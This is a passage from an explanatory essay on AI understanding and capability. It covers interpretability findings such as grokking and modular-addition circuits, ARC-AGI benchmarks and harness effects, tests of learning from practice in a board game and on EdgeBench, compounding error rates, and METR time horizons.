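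The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not trained on, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers discovered this delayed jump, which they call *grokking*, when one of them went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

Nanda's team examined the weights and worked out that the network had learned to represent numbers as rotations. It computes a + b in three steps.

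1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This gives each number a position on a circle.
2. It combines the two rotations, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

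The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step for subtracting 113. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113, so the rotation is k full turns and the score is 1.

With k = 1, however, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would each score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy could raise one of them above the correct answer, 13. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five values of k, which in the main experiment were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

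To confirm that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, and accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

The method developed gradually during training, while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped later, after a penalty on large weights had removed most of those answers. For a while, the network contained a correct general method but still failed most new sums. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, its understanding had depth before it had hold, and test scores alone would not have revealed this.

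Without such a penalty, the network didn't move to a general method, so training doesn't always produce one. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other training settings can also lead to different circuits for the same task.

Multiplication modulo a prime looked like a counterexample, because networks learned it but seemed to use a messy mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture came from the researchers' choice of mathematical tool. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. When analysed in terms of these exponents, the networks use only a few frequencies. Researchers had also missed a simple structure in the Othello network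 at first, because they described the discs as black and white.

### Good predictions without the law

That explanation doesn't account for every failure to find structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that don't involve ellipses.

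Vafa's team trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, supplying the correct force at a small share of points. A network that based its predictions on masses and distances should have learned this easily, but this network predicted the forces poorly.

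The team repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. In five samples, the software found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

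They found something similar in Othello. When they trained move-predicting networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves. This qualifies the earlier experiments, since a probe can find information that a network doesn't rely on when it learns something new. Even so, a network that had learned to predict Othello moves could then learn to identify which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

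*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa's team had set it up. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's team entered positions as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

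When the network was given 100 past positions in an orbit, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two positions, which is all that Newton's law requires, probes could read the force with an R² of 0.999. The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

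So a network trained only to predict orbits may have learned Kepler's account because it suits that task better. This is a narrow world model that would be little help if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues haven't fully answered Vafa's challenge, because their probes show that the force can be read from the network, while Vafa tested whether a network would use the law on a new problem.

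### Large language models

Researchers know the rule they hope to find in these small networks, but nobody can write down the rule for most of what a large language model does. Beckmann and Queloz describe some successes in large models, such as a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length. The circuit does this by rotating a representation of the number of characters in the line. They also cite several studies in which language models seem to do ordinary addition using several frequencies, much like the small network. But Vafa and colleagues cite one of those studies, by Nikankin and others, as evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Researchers can therefore agree on what is inside a model and still disagree about whether it amounts to a method.

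Vafa's team also tested three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each one a planet's positions and a few values of the force, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and the researchers tried only five solar systems. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether these models had learned Newton's law, and weaker still about the models of late 2026.

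Queloz and Beckmann base their picture of a relay jury on findings from large models. If that picture is right, experiments that disable parts of a network are harder to interpret. Removing the key frequencies from the addition network destroyed its performance, but if researchers disable a sound circuit in a large model, other circuits may take over and leave the answer unchanged. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann judged that researchers were still far from explaining everything these models can do.

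### From mechanisms to understanding

Evidence about how a network computes its answers can support claims of functional understanding in a way that test scores can't. We can expect the addition network to get all 12,769 sums right because we know why its method works, whereas a test score covers only the sums somebody has tried. This reasoning holds only if the network uses that method to produce its answers, so the experiments that alter or remove parts of a network are stronger evidence than the probes.

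The small networks are also counterexamples to the strongest form of the claim that deep learning can't produce understanding, namely that training can only produce memorised cases and shallow associations. They don't show how much of a large model's behaviour rests on sound methods. Freeborn adds that whether language models understand language and whether this gives them an understanding of the world are separate questions, each needing its own kind of evidence.

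This understanding may not be human-like. The Othello network needed millions of games to learn rules that a person can learn in a few minutes, and its symbols have no connection to actual discs. The addition network combines rotations on five circles, which is a correct method, but people don't add that way.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that human brains also run many processes at once. But in people the resulting abilities usually go together, and finding a sound circuit in a model doesn't show that the model's abilities do. The network trained to add modulo 113 would also need more training to add modulo 109, whereas a person who understood the method could use the new number straight away.

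## Learning unfamiliar tasks and learning from experience

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks quickly. He thought skill at any one task was a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by supplying enough training examples or built-in knowledge. The chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, couldn't have learned draughts.

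Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the technicalities, the credit a system earns on a task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, *experience* is what it sees while learning, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task differs from anything it has seen. Suppose two waiters end up knowing a new menu equally well, but one needed an evening and the other a month. The quicker one gets more credit, unless he had already served the same dishes elsewhere.

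The argument against full automation is that machines lack the ability to deal with situations they weren't trained for, such as the street brawl in Gorbatenko's example, for which the bartenders had no training. Chollet was trying to measure that ability.

### Puzzles with hidden rules

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the solver needs only basic notions such as objects and shapes to understand the rules.

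Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people solve one of these puzzles in about 30 seconds on average. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became much larger over the next four years but still did badly. They improved only when developers let them work on each puzzle during the test, either by writing out their reasoning or by training briefly on the puzzle's examples. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second.

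The foundation doubts that such scores mean what they would have meant in 2019. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, but Gemini's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt did not mention ARC or colours. A model with that much practice has a large "experience" term in Chollet's formula, so its score deserves less credit.

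### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, then work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

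The designers tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and they made the private ones harder and different in kind so that practising on the public games would be of limited use.

A machine's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the machine takes. Thinking doesn't count as an action. With a baseline of 10, a machine that takes 10 actions scores 100 per cent by this formula, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. The squaring penalises machines that find the solution by trying everything. In official tests, the foundation stops a run at five times the human median, so the machine that needs 100 actions would be stopped after 50 and score nothing on that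 level.

Later levels also carry more weight. In ARC Prize's example, a machine completes the first four levels of a five-level game. The levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the machine can score at most 10/15, or 66.7 per cent.

The foundation has changed the human baseline since launch. Machines first had to match the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level, because one lucky choice by a fast player could set an unreasonable standard. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that strong levels can partly make up for a poor one. The two changes added about half a percentage point to scores, far too little to explain what happened to them later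 in the year.

This "median player" is better than a typical person, however, because the foundation takes the median only among people who completed the level, and many didn't. On the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which is true in the sense that somebody solved each one. OpenAI estimated from the published records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

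### From under 1 per cent to 100

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four leading models that the foundation tested at launch. The models of that spring failed in ways that Mitchell would have recognised. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 game recordings and the models' written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth action that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook games for ones they knew, such as Tetris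 or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level was easy enough for this not to matter, but the model kept the same belief on the second level and made no progress.

Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was writing down something much more like the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in which order. When testers let it run code, it wrote small simulators of the games and checked their predictions against what it saw on the screen. In a maze game with moving guards, for example, it began with a program for finding routes and later added others for combat and for the guards' patrols. These are world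 models in the ordinary sense of the term, and because Astra wrote them out, nobody had to use probes to find them.

At its highest effort setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected that even if machines could solve the games, they would need far more actions than people. It now reports that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

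Many systems still can't do this. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05 per cent in September. Those results matter to anyone choosing a model, but one clear success is enough to refute the claim that deep learning can't cope with unfamiliar rules.

### One model, two scores

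Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one version of the test and 62.7 per cent in another. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it has.

The foundation had started with a plain harness and no tools because it worried that people would build their own insights into anything more elaborate. Its evidence included a harness from a team at Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on a different game. The team had designed the harness around a few public games, so the high score partly reflected what the researchers knew about such games.

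OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

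The foundation now publishes both kinds of result. In its standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The two headline figures for Astra come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

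Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) gives a more general reason for suspicion. OpenAI reported the highest score at any effort setting, and two Stanford researchers told the magazine that companies often rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. The choice of setting made little difference here, since Astra's worst result across six settings with the Provider Adapter was 96.7 per cent.

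The higher figure is the better guide to what a working system can do. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, and OpenAI's products already use its two memory features, so the foundation's objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to it. An employer would use the model and its memory together. The lower figure measures how well Astra copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. It did much worse under that condition, which matters for tasks that last longer than a game.

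### Why the foundation doesn't call it general intelligence

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra has this ability, and it said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal that the player either reaches or doesn't. These conditions don't hold in a real workplace such as a bar at closing time.

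An older objection is that tests of this kind measure talent for one sort of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), written before Astra's release, warned that Chollet's approach risks defining intelligence too narrowly for this reason. There is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond such puzzles. Simon Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reported that leading models could barely win that card game a few months earlier, but by October won more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. However, this evidence still comes from a game, and people have written about that game at length.

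Chollet's formula takes account of priors as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure priors. It measures experience by counting actions inside the game, and by that measure Astra beats most people. However, Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read, and outsiders can't check whether it also included thousands of practice games resembling these. If it did, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each private game for itself, so it would have learned a method of exploring unfamiliar games. That skill is useful and general, but narrower than the ability to learn anything.

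The score also doesn't account for cost. The foundation's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Practice at a board game

A typical attempt at one of these games took a person seven or eight minutes, but jobs last for months, and new employees are expected to get better at them. *Learning from experience* here means improving at a task by doing it repeatedly after training has ended. A system could be excellent at working out new games and still not improve at a job from one week to the next.

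Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used Earthborne Rangers to test whether models learn from experience. In this board game, a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, and it consists mostly of cards, so difficulty interpreting images isn't a great handicap. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published on 1 July 2026, models played the opening segment up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count.

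GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well at the end as at the beginning, far below an experienced player, who could achieve 20 of the 21 objectives. Much of the trouble came from fatigue, a game mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round this way, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so they had roughly half as many rounds a day as the expert.

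The models also experimented little. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck may earn twice as many points as the worst. Most of the models' games were set aside for practice, which gave them good reason to try different decks, but they mostly kept to a few of the 32 basic types. Even a written strategy guide gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI took all this as evidence that the models were still fairly limited by what they had seen in training.

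The test may have been partly at fault. Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, praised the game but thought the setup for notes and memory held the models back. It also found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to make the models tidy their notes because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure.

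On 7 October Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that a newer model, Astra, had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without realising how much it could do, and the best human player in Epoch AI's own study had also relied on it. Finding such a trick is an achievement, and a business would value an employee who did the equivalent. But a model that finds one trick may have learned little else about the game, so Epoch AI banned the card.

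A model can also score high without learning, because it may play well from the start. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* therefore compares two copies of the same model. One plays eight practice games and then two that count, and the other plays only the two that count. The *learning score* is the first copy's better result in the games that count minus the second copy's. In July these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models scored two or three.

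More recent models have done better still. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten games. The evidence on humans is limited. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its researchers' circles, and two dropped out early. It also measures people's learning within a single run, from their first two games to their last two, and thinks this may exaggerate how much they improve. Still, what looked like a basic limitation in July had largely disappeared within about five months.

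### A faster learner, or a better draft

A week after Epoch AI published its first results, researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance reported something that seemed to contradict them. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents 134 long tasks, such as rebuilding a piece of software, proving a theorem or reproducing a scientific analysis, and let them work for at least 12 hours on each. An agent could submit its work, receive a score or other feedback, and try again. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score reached after t hours closely followed the curve

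S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β determines how steep the rise is. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, so each extra hour brought less than the one before. The researchers explain the shape by supposing that every solved part of a task makes neighbouring parts easier to solve. Progress is then slow at first, because there is little to build on, and slow at the end, because little is left to do. Individual tasks were much less tidy, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

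Their most striking claim is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They measured speed as the points gained in the two hours after a first attempt, using 18 tasks where the models' first attempts were similar and averaged about 7 points. Speed grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. This growth can't continue for long on the same tasks, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most about 93 more. Eighteen tasks are also a small sample from which to infer a general law of learning.

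Some of the improvement might just be luck, because an agent that makes more attempts is more likely to find a better one. To check, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept everything it had done. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, forgot everything in between, and kept only the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about 7 points beyond what the agent learned within each two-hour attempt.

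Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could learn in ByteDance's tests and not in Epoch AI's because the tasks reward different things. An EdgeBench agent keeps improving one piece of work, and the researchers record its best score so far, so a bad idea wastes time but doesn't lower that score. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of the 224 versions it submitted raised its best score noticeably, but it could build on those and ignore the rest. In Earthborne Rangers, a player starts each game afresh and can keep only lessons from earlier games, which have to be general enough to help when different cards come up.

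Restaurant work requires both abilities. A machine that spent all afternoon improving one seating plan would show the kind of progress that EdgeBench measures. To become a better waiter over a season, it would need the other kind. The evidence of improvement there is newer and comes mainly from one board game.

### Notes and weights

Apart from the brief retraining on ARC puzzles, all of the learning described so far relied on notes or saved reasoning and left the weights unchanged. By contrast, when a person learns to carry three plates, the practice changes her brain, and afterwards she doesn't need to consult anything.

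Notes are cheap, and an owner can read, correct or quickly delete them. But a note helps only if the model notices the lesson, words it so that it applies to later cases, finds it again at the right moment and acts on it. In July, models were failing at the first two of these steps. How much a model can keep in view also matters. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 6 points higher when it could hold a million tokens at once than when it could hold 200,000, even though it could save unlimited files in both cases. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words.

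The alternative is to change the weights. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC contest trained a modest network of 4 billion weights on invented puzzles, then trained it again during the test, and scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Those changes needed to last only for the test. Changes that accumulate over months run into *catastrophic forgetting*, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small network sums involving the number 1, then sums involving the number 2. It soon lost the first set, because the new training altered weights on which the old sums depended. Research on preventing this is called *continual learning*.

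Developers partly get round the problem by training new versions centrally on a mix of old and new material. New versions now come out quickly. GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 appeared within eleven weeks. But every customer gets the same version. It will have no record that "the usual" means the chicken without the sauce for the regular at table six, unless that is in the notes.

Agents that rely on notes and tools can also forget. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested agents on 802 office and computer tasks while gradually adding tools, written skills and specialist helper agents to the harness. The weights never changed, but agents began to fail at tasks they had managed before, apparently because they had more options to choose from. In the worst case, which involved extra helper agents, the score for retaining earlier abilities was minus 34.7 per cent.

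Agents also have trouble turning experience into general improvements to their own software. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports a study from October in which models revised their own harnesses after trying five ARC-AGI-3 games. They then did clearly better on those five games, but on 20 others the average gain was 2.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4), so the true effect on new games may well have been zero. Human engineers have designed harnesses that reach the maximum score on the public games.

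## Reliability and finished work

A robot waiter that can learn a new menu in an afternoon still has to serve hundreds of tables without a serious mistake. Most jobs consist of many small steps, so a system that rarely gets any single step wrong may still often fail at the whole job.

### How small errors compound

The formula for a faultless run of allergy orders also applies to the steps of a single task if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 100 steps correctly. To finish 99 per cent of such tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time.

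People make mistakes on long projects but still finish them, because they notice and fix many of those mistakes. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error. The chance of completing them all without an error is 37 per cent. If somebody checks every step, catches 90 per cent of the errors and has those steps redone, the error rate per step falls to about 0.1 per cent and the chance of success rises to 90 per cent. If the checker catches only half of the errors, the chance is about 60 per cent, the same as if the original error rate had been halved.

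Checking works only if the checker can see the error while there is still time to correct it. A second waiter who also doesn't know that frangipane contains almonds won't catch the mistake, and a check made after the customer has eaten the dessert is too late. Checking also takes work, and if a person has to do it, the machine hasn't taken over the whole job.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because errors are often not independent. For example, a waiter who is wrong only about frangipane will make no mistakes for weeks if nobody orders it, while one who gets one order in a hundred wrong at random could make a mistake on any shift.

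### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that most people can answer in about a minute. They put together 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same kind of task. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

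Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right. The researchers also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model got a question right on c of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One wrong answer in six lowers that chance from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the four questions' chances multiplied together. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter score, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4 per cent.

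Small differences in accuracy on single answers can therefore become large differences on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

But Astra's errors compounded much less than the simple formula predicts. It got 97.8 per cent of single answers right, and if its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It did better because it mostly failed the same questions every time. In four tries at a question, it was right at least once 97.9 per cent of the time and right on all four 97.5 per cent of the time. So Astra is dependable on the questions it can answer, but having it try again hardly helps with the others. Less capable models were more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect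 score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

Using a different model as the checker does not reliably solve the problem either, because models from different companies tend to fail the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they had little trouble with the other three variants.

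Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73 per cent of them to visual perception. In these, the models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning didn't help much with visual questions. When the researchers made Gemini 4 Carbon reason only briefly, its stricter score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. GPT-3.5 did much the same with the transparent bag of popcorn.

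These error rates are higher than a user would see with everyday questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it. Four people also attempted each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them could solve. People still made mistakes on the questions in the final test, where 90.8 per cent of their answers were correct. On a single try, the best models do better than a typical person, but nobody has measured how often a person would get 16 in a row.

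However, people and models make different mistakes. People did best on the visual questions and worst on arithmetic and logic, whereas models did the reverse. Workplaces have long had ways to catch human mistakes, such as asking a colleague to check a sum, but few have a procedure for catching mistakes in simple visual tasks, such as counting the mugs on a table.

### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rate changes with the length of a task. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, have agents attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. The agent itself may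 take much less time.

Horizons have grown very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

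Errors compound over longer tasks. If an agent had the same chance of making a fatal error in every hour's worth of work, moving from a horizon of 110 minutes to one of 40 hours would require that chance to fall by a factor of about 22. The agent could achieve this by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them, as when it runs its program, sees it crash and repairs it. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons up to 2025 primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

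A 50 per cent success rate is also far below what most employers would accept from someone working unsupervised. Under the same simple assumption, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 35 minutes. METR's curves may not follow this assumption exactly, but the calculation shows how much the horizon shrinks when work must be more reliable.

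The horizons themselves are quite uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

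A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

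Software is also easy to check, because an agent can run a program and see whether it works. During training, developers can automatically reward a model for correct code, which is harder to do for work whose quality is a matter of judgement. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. He calculated that, at 80 per cent success, horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to estimate the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But OpenAI reports a difference in the same direction, and it has no incentive to understate what its models can do.

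### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on the platform Upwork. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, and clients paid an average of about $600. One client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone, and needs a 3D model and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another, a tree-care company, supplies a recorded voice-over and wants a one-minute animated advertisement to go with it.

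The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

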